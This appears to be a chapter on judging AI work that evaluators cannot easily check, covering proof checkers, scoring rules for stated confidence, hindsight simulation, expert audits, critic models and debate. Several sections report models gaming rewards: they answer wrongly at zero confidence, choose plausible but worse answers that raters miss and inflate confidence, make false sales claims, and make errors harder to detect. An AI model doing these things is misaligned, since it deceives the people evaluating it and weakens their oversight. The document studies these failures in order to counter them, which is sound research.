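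This is consistent with the poor results on proposals, because choosing a problem is a different skill from designing experiments for a problem someone else has chosen, and the two tests used different sets of models. It is also evidence that evaluation can work even when a model outperforms the experts. The model's score depends on how its experiments turn out, so describing them persuasively doesn't raise the score.

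A model can mislead more easily when it reports on its own research. A manager who commissions work on an unsolved problem may have little besides the write-up to judge it by, and would then reward the description as well as the result.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A strong objection to the prediction is that some work, like Goldman's moon landing, is far easier to check than to produce. In mathematics, for example, proof checkers let people confirm results that they couldn't have found and may not be able to follow.

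To use a proof checker such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI model writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. The software verifies that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. A gap in the argument makes the check fail, however confident the accompanying prose is. The detection rate for errors in the proof itself is close to 1 and stays there as the theorems get harder. A model trained to produce proofs that pass the check can't earn its reward by bluffing.

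*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a newly announced Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. Few people could judge a proof of it by reading, but the formal statement of the hypothesis is only a few lines long once the standard definitions are in place, and many mathematicians can confirm that the statement is accurate.

Most mathematical writing is still informal, however, so readers have to look for mistakes themselves, and only a handful of specialists may be able to judge any one result. These specialists can overlook a wrong sign, but a proof checker would catch one that invalidated a step.

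### What a proof checker leaves to people

Someone still has to make sure that the formal theorem means what its author says it means. Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a careless definition made "prime" mean "odd", the formal version would be trivial to prove, since every even number is 1 plus an odd number. The proof would pass the check without proving anything about primes. Other errors are harder to spot. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, because there are no negative numbers, so a familiar formula can mean something different there.

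Readers also need to know which assumptions a proof relies on. Lean can list them, so readers can easily see whether the author has added an unproved one. They can do all this without following the whole argument, so a mathematician who could never have found the proof may still be able to judge what it establishes.

A valid proof can still be unimportant or repeat an old result under a new name. A bluffer who can't fake a proof can still exaggerate what a valid one achieves, for example by describing a special case as a major advance. Deciding what counts as progress on a problem takes the same kind of judgement as choosing between research proposals.

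### Which kinds of work the prediction covers

The prediction is most plausible for work that the evaluator couldn't have done and can't independently test before deciding on the reward. Legal and medical advice often fit this description, as do research proposals, business strategy and a researcher's summary of inconclusive experiments. The prediction applies poorly to formal proofs, games and experiments with a measured score, however far the work exceeds human ability. Software falls in between because running a program exposes only some of its faults.

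The same project often includes both kinds of work. The furniture maker could ask an AI model to write a program that forecasts demand and then advise her on whether to build the factory. She can run the program on past sales and check its arithmetic, but she can't check whether the model's assumptions about the next five years are right.

A model's success at work people can check can also make them less careful in judging work they can't. Recchia and colleagues worry that even highly trained judges may assume a model is competent at a task because it is competent at so many others. Jones and colleagues found that a record of correct answers helped a model talk people out of a true belief.

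Some of that trust is reasonable because abilities often go together, but there are exceptions. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models at general tasks for AI agents when Baig and colleagues tested them, yet both scored near chance at predicting which research proposals experts would prefer. A model's proof of a famous theorem is little evidence that its forecast of furniture sales is right, though a client who has watched it prove the theorem may be tempted to believe the forecast.

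## Scoring stated confidence against outcomes

If the furniture maker pays her consultants only for being right, the one who said 90% earns the same as the one who said 60%, whether or not demand rises, so exaggerating doesn't lower a consultant's pay. But once she knows the outcome, she can base their pay on their stated confidence as well as their answer. Weather forecasters and AI researchers have both tried scoring confidence this way, using much the same formula.

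### The Brier score

In 1950, the statistician Glenn Brier proposed a way to score weather forecasts that take the form of probabilities. Let *q* be the confidence someone states in an answer, and let *a* be 1 if the answer turns out to be right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is

(*q* − *a*)²,

and lower scores are better. The consultant who said 90% scores 0.01 if demand rises and 0.81 if it doesn't. The one who said 60% scores 0.16 or 0.36.

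If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast. The term before it is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so stating one's true probability gives the best average score. That makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. A consultant with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.24 by saying 60% and 0.33 by saying 90%.

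The squaring is essential, because if the furniture maker charged each consultant the plain distance between *q* and *a*, the average charge would be *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*). When *p* is above 50%, this charge falls as *q* rises, so a consultant who was 60% sure would do best to claim 100%.

Honesty gives the best score on average, but not every time. On a single question, the consultant who said 90% scores better whenever the answer is right, which happens 60% of the time. If both consultants give the same answers to ten unrelated questions, each stating the same confidence as before, the calibrated one has the better total about 83% of the time. With fifty questions, the figure is about 99%. The furniture maker should therefore pay each consultant according to his score rather than award a prize for the best score, because a prize for one question would usually go to the exaggerator.

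The Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards knowledge. Suppose it rains on 60% of days. A forecaster who says 60% every day is calibrated and averages 0.24. A second forecaster says 90% on half the days and 30% on the rest. If she is calibrated at both levels, she averages 0.15. Plous, in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, explains that the Brier score can be split into three parts, one of which measures calibration. He also warns against judging calibration by averages alone. Someone who is right 80% of the time, but says 60% for half the answers and 100% for the other half, has an average confidence of 80% and may still have misjudged the chances of every answer.

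### Weather forecasters, physicians and finance chiefs

Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, describe American programmes in which forecasters gave probabilities for rain and the day's highest and lowest temperatures, and conclude that forecasters can do this reliably. Plous plots later data on rain forecasts beside data on physicians' diagnoses of pneumonia. The forecasters were almost perfectly calibrated, while the physicians were badly overconfident. According to a book quoted in The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate*, it rained almost 90% of the time when forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, but only about 15% of patients had pneumonia when doctors gave a 90% chance of it.

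The usual explanation is feedback, which forecasters get within a day and doctors may never get. Expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers also get regular feedback, and Plous reports that they show little or no overconfidence. But doctors also have a reason to overstate. Missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering a needless X-ray, and a doctor who says "90%" may partly mean that the patient needs one. Stone and Opel note that the physicians in this study judged from a physical examination. This limited evidence explains their frequent errors but not their high confidence.

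Clear feedback isn't always enough to calibrate confidence. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from finance chiefs over ten years. Their ranges were meant to have an 80% chance of containing the actual return, but did so only 36% of the time. If returns follow a bell curve and the ranges were centred correctly, they needed to be about 2.7 times as wide. Since all the executives were forecasting the same market, the forecasts cover only about a decade of returns, and a few unusually volatile years could make even sensible forecasts look overconfident. That can't easily explain a shortfall of 44 percentage points, but it makes the exact figure less certain.

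*The Persistence of Miscalibration*, by Boutros, Bendavid and colleagues, followed individual finance chiefs through 14,800 forecasts over 12 years. The executives widened their ranges considerably after a miss, but even those with the longest records never became calibrated. Benefits Canada reports that the average increase was about 7.5 percentage points, when proper calibration required another 23.1.

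A finance chief who predicts the market a year ahead needs 12 years to see about a dozen separate outcomes, which a weather forecaster sees in two weeks. Forecasting the market is also a small part of the job. The executives Ben-David and colleagues surveyed had little to gain by bluffing, so their overconfidence was probably sincere. The researchers found that executives who were miscalibrated about the market were similarly miscalibrated about their own firms.

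### What feedback and training change

Weather forecasters differ from doctors and executives in many ways besides the feedback they get, so experiments are a better test of what feedback does. In *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, Niu and Harvey (2022) asked people to predict inflation and then told them the actual figure. This made them less overconfident, and the improvement lasted after the feedback stopped. Niu and Harvey conclude that people had learned about their own biases and weren't just responding to a temporary incentive. More feedback didn't help further.

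Sieck and Arkes (2005) found overconfidence harder to reduce. Their participants used five facts about prospective jurors to guess whether each favoured physician-assisted suicide. They could consult a statistical equation that was right 77% of the time, but they seldom did, and they performed worse than the equation. In two experiments, neither the correct answers nor feedback about calibration reduced their overconfidence. In a third, more thorough calibration feedback did reduce it, and participants then relied more on the equation and made better judgements.

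A course can also make people less confident without making them better at knowing when they are right. For *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial course. The course showed analysts the correct answers to practice questions, and how often they had been right compared with how often they had expected to be. It also taught them techniques such as assuming an answer is wrong and thinking of reasons why.

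When the analysts had to give ranges they were 90% sure contained a city's population, they were overconfident before the course and better calibrated after it. When they had to choose which of two cities was larger, they were underconfident before the course and more so afterwards. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course shifted analysts towards lower confidence and didn't improve their ability to monitor their own judgement. The study had no untrained comparison group, but practice alone can't easily explain why the same analysts improved on one task and got worse on the other.

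Higher stakes don't necessarily help people who sincerely believe they are right. Plous describes an experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein in which 13 of 19 people agreed to bet money on answers they had rated at odds of 50 to 1 or better. If those odds had been accurate, they would have been wrong on no more than 2% of the answers, but they were wrong on 12%. All 13 would have lost money if the experimenters had collected. A proper scoring rule removes any gain from exaggerating a known probability, but forecasters still have to work out what the probability is, and their record of past scores may help them do that more than the money attached to the scores.

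Evaluators can also make forecasters underconfident. Kelly and Mandel cite research on more than 2,000 intelligence forecasts that found analysts underconfident, especially where the pressure to justify their judgements was probably highest. Analysts may hedge to avoid blame, which is safer if a manager remembers a confident mistake for years but soon forgets a confident success. The Brier score discourages underconfidence as well as overconfidence, because saying 60% when the true probability is 90% worsens the score by as much, on average, as saying 90% when it is 60%.

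### Forecasting tournaments

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament in which university teams forecast political and economic events. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Thousands of its volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of questions that had clear answers and usually resolved within months. The project published their Brier scores on leaderboards.

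The volunteers were much better calibrated than the experts in Tetlock's earlier study of political judgement. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, found that over three years the volunteers' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about three percentage points. But the tournament combined scoring with training and selection, and the evidence for each differs.

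The evidence on training is the strongest, because the project randomly assigned volunteers to receive it or not. A short course on probability made forecasts more accurate, and Moore and colleagues found that it also reduced overconfidence. But everyone received scores, so training may work only when people can see their scores.

The project put the top 2% of each year's forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. They kept outperforming the others in later years. If their first-year scores had been mostly luck, they would have fallen back towards the average, so the scores must have measured a lasting skill. It is harder to say how much of their later success came from that skill, since they also gained better teammates and a title to live up to.

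Superforecasters are a poor example of what practice can do for everyone else, because the project chose them for having already done well. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) lists them with bridge players and weather forecasters as evidence that good calibration is possible, and argues that people can build it through habit, feedback and repetition without being brilliant. Superforecasters do show that some people can be well calibrated, but the project's randomised training is better evidence that others can improve.

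The tournament had no group of unscored forecasters, so it can't isolate the effect of scoring. Comparing the volunteers with Tetlock's earlier experts doesn't isolate it either, because the experts were different people and many of their questions were about events years away. But nobody could have selected the top 2% without scoring.

### Rewarding a model for its stated confidence

AI developers can apply a scoring rule directly, by making it the reward in training. When answers are easy to check, the usual reward is 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as on most benchmarks. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* with each answer and subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward:

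*a* − (*q* − *a*)².

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 10% confidence, a right answer earns 0.19 and a wrong one loses only 0.01. Using the earlier result for the average Brier score, the expected reward is

*p* − (*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

An honest model states *q* = *p*, and its expected score is *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance, the expected score is 0.36 for the first and 0.09 for the second.

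Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from two passages. They had removed one or both passages from two thirds of the questions, so low confidence was often warranted. They then tested the model on new questions of the same kind and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. The table gives calibration error in percentage points.

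| Reward in training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

The model trained only on correctness was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 37 points, as one would expect if it stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its confidence also did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one should usually have the higher confidence. It did 50% of the time for the model trained on correctness, which is no better than chance, and 69% of the time for the model trained with the Brier score.

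The researchers also had the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. To test whether this explained the improvement, they gave the model trained on correctness the same instruction, and its error fell only from 37 points to 34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of 9 points even without the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

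Training on mathematics gave similar results. Accuracy was almost the same under both rewards (72.9% and 72.7%), but the Brier score reduced calibration error from 26 points to 10.

### When giving a wrong answer pays

The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. With the Brier score alone, an honest model's expected reward is −*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 0 or 1. If a model isn't sure of the right answer, it can give one that is certainly wrong, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Adding a point for correctness prevents this, but only if the Brier score doesn't count for too much. If the designers multiply it by *k*, the expected reward becomes

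*p* − *kp*(1 − *p*).

With *k* = 2, this is negative whenever *p* is below 50%. A model with a 30% chance of being right loses 0.12 on average if it tries to answer, and nothing if it writes nonsense with zero confidence.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models learn to do this. With the Brier score alone, Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions. Compared with training on correctness alone, using *k* = 2 lowered accuracy on questions with missing passages from 63% to 53% on the easy ones and from 21% to under 10% on the hard ones. Accuracy hardly changed on one set of mathematics problems but fell to almost zero on a harder set. Sometimes the model wrote "Unknown" with zero confidence. A user might prefer that to a guess, but on the harder mathematics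 problems it replaced many answers that would have been right.

With Damani and colleagues' reward, where *k* = 1, accuracy stayed close to what training on correctness alone achieved. Tan and colleagues also compared eight rewards under which a model can't gain by answering wrongly on purpose. Rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfidence. The other seven were proper scoring rules, which have the same best strategy but differ in how heavily they penalize small departures from it. Those that penalized overconfidence more heavily generally produced less of it. The main exception was a model whose answers were often in the wrong format, which distorted its accuracy.

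Their analysis connects these rewards to Kalai and colleagues' confidence targets. Suppose the designers draw a target *t* at random after the model states its confidence, and count the answer only if that confidence is above *t*. If the model overstates its confidence, its answer will sometimes count when the penalty makes the expected reward negative. If the designers draw targets in proportion to 1 − *t*, favoring low ones, the average reward equals the one Damani and colleagues used.

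### Training confidence separately

Another way to stop a model from giving up on hard questions is to leave its answers out of the training. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-8B answer trivia questions first, then trained only the confidence it stated afterwards. They used the logarithmic score, another proper rule, which gives log *q* for a right answer and log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. A mistake scores −2.3 at 90% confidence and −4.6 at 99%. At 100% it would score negative infinity, so they capped the penalty.

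Calibration error on new trivia questions fell from 35 points to 2, while accuracy stayed at 63%. In the same test, PPO-M and PPO-C, which match confidence to raters' approval, left the error at 33 and 36 points, though neither was designed specifically for trivia.

The training carried over well to medical exam questions, where calibration error fell from 45 points to 11. On common-sense questions the error stayed at about 29 points, but the model's confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

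Even an answer key can be a slightly faulty evaluator. Bani-Harouni and colleagues counted a trivia answer as correct if it shared enough words with the reference answer. Damani and colleagues required an exact match on their passage questions, so a correct answer in different words could count as wrong. In both cases, the model learned how likely its answer was to pass the test, which is close but not identical to how likely it was to be true.

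### An AI judge in place of the answer key

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) tests a calibrated AI judge as a substitute for an answer key, which many tasks lack. The judge, a model with about 26 billion parameters, reads a problem and a solution and gives the probability that the final answer is correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor adjusted these probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then used the adjusted probabilities as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, on mathematics problems.

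| Source of reward | Accuracy on 500 test problems |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| The same kind of judge, less well calibrated | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge worked as well as the answer key, but its lead over the less calibrated judge could be due to chance because Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each version of the training only once. The judge also had a large advantage over the model it was judging, the reverse of the situation in which AI work exceeds the evaluator's expertise.

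A second experiment used only problems that the starting model usually got wrong, and also gave partial credit for steps before a solution's first error. The judge was overconfident on these problems, giving answers an average 28% chance of being correct when only 17% were. The trained model scored 74.1% on the test, against 75.3% with the answer key, a difference that could be chance. The judge read code without running it, and the code answers it originally rated above 90% were right only 74% of the time. A hundred labelled examples of code reduced its calibration error from 14 points to 9.

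This work calibrates the judge, not the model in training, which never states a confidence. But it suggests what would happen if developers used such a judge to score stated confidence. When the judge's label is a probability instead of 0 or 1, the model does best under the Brier score by stating the average label. If the model couldn't tell which of the hard problems it had solved, it would learn to state 28% confidence on them when 17% of its answers were correct.

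### Calibration to a faulty rater

Human raters can mislead a model in the same way. Suppose a rater accepts every right answer but catches only half of the wrong ones, and an answer has a 40% chance of being right. There is also a 30% chance that the answer is wrong and the rater misses the error, so the rater accepts it 70% of the time. If the model's stated confidence is scored against the rater's verdicts, the model gets the best average reward by stating 70%.

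In general, if *d* is the detection rate, the model learns to state

*q* = 1 − *d*(1 − *p*).

| True chance of being right | Stated if the rater catches every error | Stated if the rater catches half | Stated if the rater catches a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| 40% | 40% | 70% | 88% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 96% |

A developer who tested this model against the same rater would find it perfectly calibrated. At the 35% detection rate that Wen and colleagues measured on their reading task after training, the model would state over 82% confidence in an answer that had a 50% chance of being correct. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that errors in judging correctness may affect a model's confidence.

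People can go wrong in the same way without any reward. A doctor whose diagnoses are right 40% of the time, but who hears about only half of her mistakes, will seem to be right 70% of the time. Keeping careful records will make that figure more precise, but it will still be wrong because the records will omit the mistakes she never hears about.

If the detection rate *d* is the same for every answer, better answers still get higher confidence, and a developer who knows *d* can recover the true probability as 1 − (1 − *q*)/*d*. But some errors are easier to catch than others, and a model can learn which. Suppose it can give a plain answer or an elaborate one. The plain answer is right 60% of the time, and the rater always catches its errors. The elaborate answer is right only 20% of the time, but the rater catches only a quarter of its errors. The rater therefore accepts the plain answer 60%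 of the time and the elaborate one 80% of the time. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, the plain answer earns 0.36 on average and the elaborate one 0.64, so the model learns to give the worse answer and claim 80% confidence in it. The proof that better answers earn more still holds, but only if "better" means more likely to be accepted.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest extending their method to tasks without an answer key by taking the verdict from an AI judge or a reward model trained on human preferences. That would make the method much more widely useful, but the model would also be calibrated to the judge's mistakes. Subtracting the Brier score removes the incentive to claim more confidence than the evaluator's verdicts justify, but it doesn't make those verdicts more accurate.

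### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

Developers might avoid faulty raters by training a model's confidence only on questions with reliable answers and hoping that the training carries over to other questions. Results on unfamiliar tasks are encouraging but incomplete. Damani and colleagues' reward cut calibration error on other tasks from 46 points to 21 when they trained on passages, and from 49 to 25 when they trained on mathematics, but an error of 21 points is still large. On unfamiliar tasks, the model also sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same question in separate attempts, with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

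The models seem to have learned more than the intelligence analysts did. On tasks outside its training, the model trained on passages gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one 68% of the time, up from 54% before training. Llama-3-8B improved from 51% to 66% on the medical questions. Simply becoming less confident about everything would not have made the models better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, so some ability to recognise their own mistakes evidently carried over.

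All of these tests needed an answer key, however, so they measure transfer to unfamiliar questions, not to uncheckable ones. Transfer to uncheckable questions is probably harder, partly because those questions are often hard themselves. Plous reports that people tend to be most overconfident when their accuracy is close to chance, and Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge was overconfident on the hardest mathematics problems. The signs of a reliable answer may also differ. A model can do well at trivia by noticing whether a fact is familiar, but familiarity with the furniture trade is little help in predicting whether demand will rise over the next five years.

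A model trained on checkable questions might learn to estimate whether an answer is true, or whether a grader would mark it correct. With a good answer key, the two estimates are the same and earn the same reward, so training can't favor one over the other. They differ when an answer is wrong but persuasive, which is when an evaluator who can't check the answer most needs the model's confidence to be accurate.

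The finance chiefs who were miscalibrated about the stock market were also miscalibrated about their own firms. If overconfidence is partly a stable trait, the furniture maker could learn something about her consultants by scoring them on fifty questions that resolve within a month. But a consultant who knew about the test could answer those questions carefully and still bluff about the factory.

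Researchers could test transfer more directly with questions whose answers are hidden than with questions that have none. They could train a model's confidence on mathematics and trivia, then have it forecast events that nobody can yet check and score it when the outcomes arrive. They could also ask specialised questions that experts can judge but ordinary raters can't, and compare the model's confidence with both the raters' acceptance rate and the experts' verdicts. If its confidence matched the raters' judgments where they disagreed with the experts, the model would have learned to predict approval.

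## Getting evidence to evaluators when outcomes are late, costly or hard to judge

Scoring a consultant's stated confidence works only if the furniture maker can find out whether his answer was right. How an evaluator can find out depends on what makes the answer hard to check. The furniture maker could learn the demand for furniture by waiting five years. Waiting wouldn't tell a car owner whether the old engine had needed only an adjustment, but a second mechanic might be able to.

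An aid can give an evaluator new evidence, or only more reasons to believe what the adviser told her. Either is likely to make her more confident in her verdict, so an aid is worth having only if it makes her right more often, and in particular if it helps her catch more wrong answers.

### Judging after simulated consequences

One response to late outcomes is to delay part of the payment until they arrive. The furniture maker could hold back half of each fee for five years and release it according to how well the forecast scored. Consultants would charge more to make up for the wait, and a developer who needs thousands of ratings this month can't wait for outcomes.

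Liang and colleagues replaced the wait for real outcomes with a simulation, in a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). In ordinary RLHF, a rater who has just read an assistant's advice to a customer has to imagine the result of following it, and the advice influences what the rater imagines. In RLHS, a language model first simulates what the customer does next and what happens as a result, and the rater judges the conversation only after seeing this outcome. An assistant can still make a sale by falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution, but the rater can then see that the customer didn't get 8K.

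In the simulated shop, the best purchase scores 1 and buying nothing scores 0. Customers averaged −0.71 when their Llama-2-7B assistant was trained on immediate ratings and 0.18 when it was trained with RLHS. RLHS also helped assistants that recommended restaurants and online courses.

Liang and colleagues then tested two finished shop assistants with 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, asked about the products, and decided whether to buy one. Participants rated the assistant before buyers learned whether their product met the requirement. After that, everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers could return the product.

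| Result | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained with RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows that immediate ratings are a poor guide, since people were about equally happy with both assistants until they learned what they had bought. The result is also encouraging for developers, because the more truthful assistant scored almost as high on immediate satisfaction. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, with replies the models had written in advance.

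### When the simulator is wrong

Outcomes in this shop were easy to simulate because a table listed every product's features. Liang and colleagues also tried a weaker simulator, replacing the 70-billion-parameter model with the assistant's own small model. In the same shop, the average value of a purchase fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

A simple calculation suggests why a mediocre simulator can still be useful. Suppose it predicts the right outcome with probability *a*, and its errors have nothing to do with the advice. If raters approve whatever advice the simulation bears out, they approve correct advice with probability *a* and wrong advice with probability 1 − *a*. Correct advice therefore has an advantage of

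*a* − (1 − *a*) = 2*a* − 1.

That is 80 percentage points for a simulator that is right 90% of the time, 20 points for one that is right 60% of the time, and zero for one that is right half the time. As long as the advantage is positive, a large number of ratings will still favour correct advice on average.

Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous. If a simulator always predicts that housing booms will last, it will reward a consultant who recommends a new factory in every boom. Liang and colleagues correctly argue that an assistant has no incentive to distort a simulation that is independent of what it tells the customer. But the assistant can still learn to give advice that suits the simulator's mistakes, much as a policy learns to suit those of a reward model.

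A developer could look for such patterns by testing the simulator on the past, for example by giving it furniture sales up to 2015 and comparing its predictions with what happened by 2020. The simulator would have to be a model whose training data didn't cover what happened after 2015. Shopping outcomes give new evidence because the simulator has information about features that the customer can't see. But a simulator may have no better information than the consultants about furniture demand five years from now, and the furniture maker would then be using one unproven forecast to judge another.

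### Random audits by experts

When the truth is available but expensive, an evaluator can buy it for a sample of the answers. Suppose routine raters catch 20% of wrong answers and experts catch 90%. If an expert replaces the routine rater on one answer in ten, chosen at random, the overall detection rate is

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 90% = 27%.

If the penalty for a caught error is three times the reward for an accepted answer, an adviser never loses on average by bluffing when the evaluator catches 25% or fewer of his errors. The audits raise the detection rate only slightly above 25%, so he still gains on average by answering whenever his chance of being right is above 7%.

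The table shows the effect of additional audits. Its last column gives the penalty that would deter advisers who are less than 50% likely to be right.

| Share of answers audited | Detection rate | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above | Penalty needed for a threshold of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0% | 9 |
| 10% | 27% | 7% | 6.4 |
| 43% | 50% | 50% | 3 |
| All | 90% | 72% | 1.2 |

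An evaluator who audits a tenth of the answers can reach the 50% threshold either by auditing four times as many or by roughly doubling the penalty. Raising the penalty avoids paying experts for more audits, but the adviser has to be able to pay it, and it also falls on honest people. Suppose evaluators mistake 2% of correct answers for errors. An adviser who is always right then loses an average of 8% of his fees at a penalty of 3 and 15% at a penalty of 6.4, so cautious advisers may leave before reckless ones do.

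Larger penalties also don't help a client who can punish advisers only by no longer hiring those she catches making errors. She will choose better advisers only if she catches more errors.

Rare audits with enormous penalties make poor training signals, even though a developer can set the penalty in the training program to any number. If a model is wrong 40% of the time and experts audit one answer in a hundred, they will catch no errors in about 70% of batches of 100 answers. The other batches will change the model abruptly because the penalty is so large.

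Audits should be random partly because people are bad at choosing what to check. In a study by Sah and colleagues, participants paid to check hesitant advisers more than twice as often as confident ones. Random selection would have prevented this imbalance. An evaluator can also check answers she finds suspicious, but an adviser who can predict every check can bluff on the answers that won't be checked.

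A random sample also shows how often the routine raters catch errors. If experts find 300 errors in 1,000 audited answers and routine raters had passed 240 of them, the routine detection rate is about 20%. A developer who repeated the measurement during training would see if the model's errors were becoming harder to catch, as they did in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

Auditing even a small sample can take considerable time. If a routine check takes 3 minutes and an expert's takes 50, having an expert check a tenth of the answers instead raises the average time per answer from 3 minutes to 7.7. The auditor must also know more than the raters, or at least notice different things. When OpenAI had a second contractor review answers that another had called "flawless", the second contractor rated only 6% of them poorly.

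### Critics that point to errors

That figure comes from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether a model can supply the expertise that raters lack. The critic, CriticGPT, reads a question and an answer, quotes the parts of the answer that look wrong, and explains the problem. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only inside a safe folder, and the critic explained how an attacker could bypass the check by choosing a similar folder name.

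To train the critic, contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and recorded what they had changed. They tried to choose bugs that an existing critic would miss at least one time in three. Contractors then compared critiques of these programs. A reward model learned to predict their preferences, and the critic learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

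Comparisons were more consistent when the bug's location was known. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests. This remedy for missing ground truth therefore depended on people creating some for training.

CriticGPT found substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each program. On ChatGPT's own errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know particular software libraries.

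The critic also invented bugs. Longer critiques caught more real problems but also included more false ones, and nobody knows which balance would be best for training. People who edited the critic's output found about as many bugs as the critic alone and passed on fewer invented ones, which suggests they checked its claims instead of just trusting them.

A critique gives the reader new evidence when she can confirm it, for example by running a program on the input that is supposed to break it. If she can't confirm it, an invented bug may persuade her as much as a real one. So critics probably help most when mistakes are hard to find but easy to confirm.

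McAleese and colleagues then ran the critic on answers that contractors had rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. When the critic reported a problem, reviewers using its help agreed 24% of the time that the problem was serious. Comparing this with the 6% found by unaided reviewers overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. The critic still found hundreds of errors that the first rater had missed.

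They didn't test whether ratings made with a critic's help produce a better model, because that would have been too expensive. They also warn that critics could introduce consistent errors of their own into the ratings.

### Debate and verified quotations

A single critic might be wrong or misleading, so in 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so that the debater with the true answer would usually win.

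In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of a model a science-fiction story and a question with two possible answers. Each copy defended a different answer for three rounds, and then a judge who couldn't read the story chose between the answers. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, called a consultant, who defended the wrong answer half the time. The table shows how often judges were right.

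| Judge | Question only | Single consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the advisers more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 arguments and keeping the one that another model found most convincing. This made AI judges less accurate when they heard from a single consultant, but more accurate when they heard from two opposing debaters who had both read the same story.

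The debaters could also prove that a quotation came from the story, because software marked it as verified if it matched the text exactly. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without the software, a debater could have made up a different story in which its answer was correct.

Software can easily check that a quotation appears in the text, but someone still has to notice when it is misleading and doesn't support the claim. In a debate, the opponent has the text and a reason to object. Judges' mistakes most often came from debaters who had the right answer but chose their quotations badly.

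The debaters could read the story and the judge couldn't, so debate had a clear way to supply evidence. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see the whole problem but was a weaker model. On every task, debate beat a consultant assigned a side at random. But where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

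A consultant assigned to defend a randomly chosen answer is also a weak baseline. Real assistants usually defend the answer they reasoned their way to, and on many subjects that answer is right more than half the time. A fairer test would let the consultant choose its own answer.

### When a critic helps the judge

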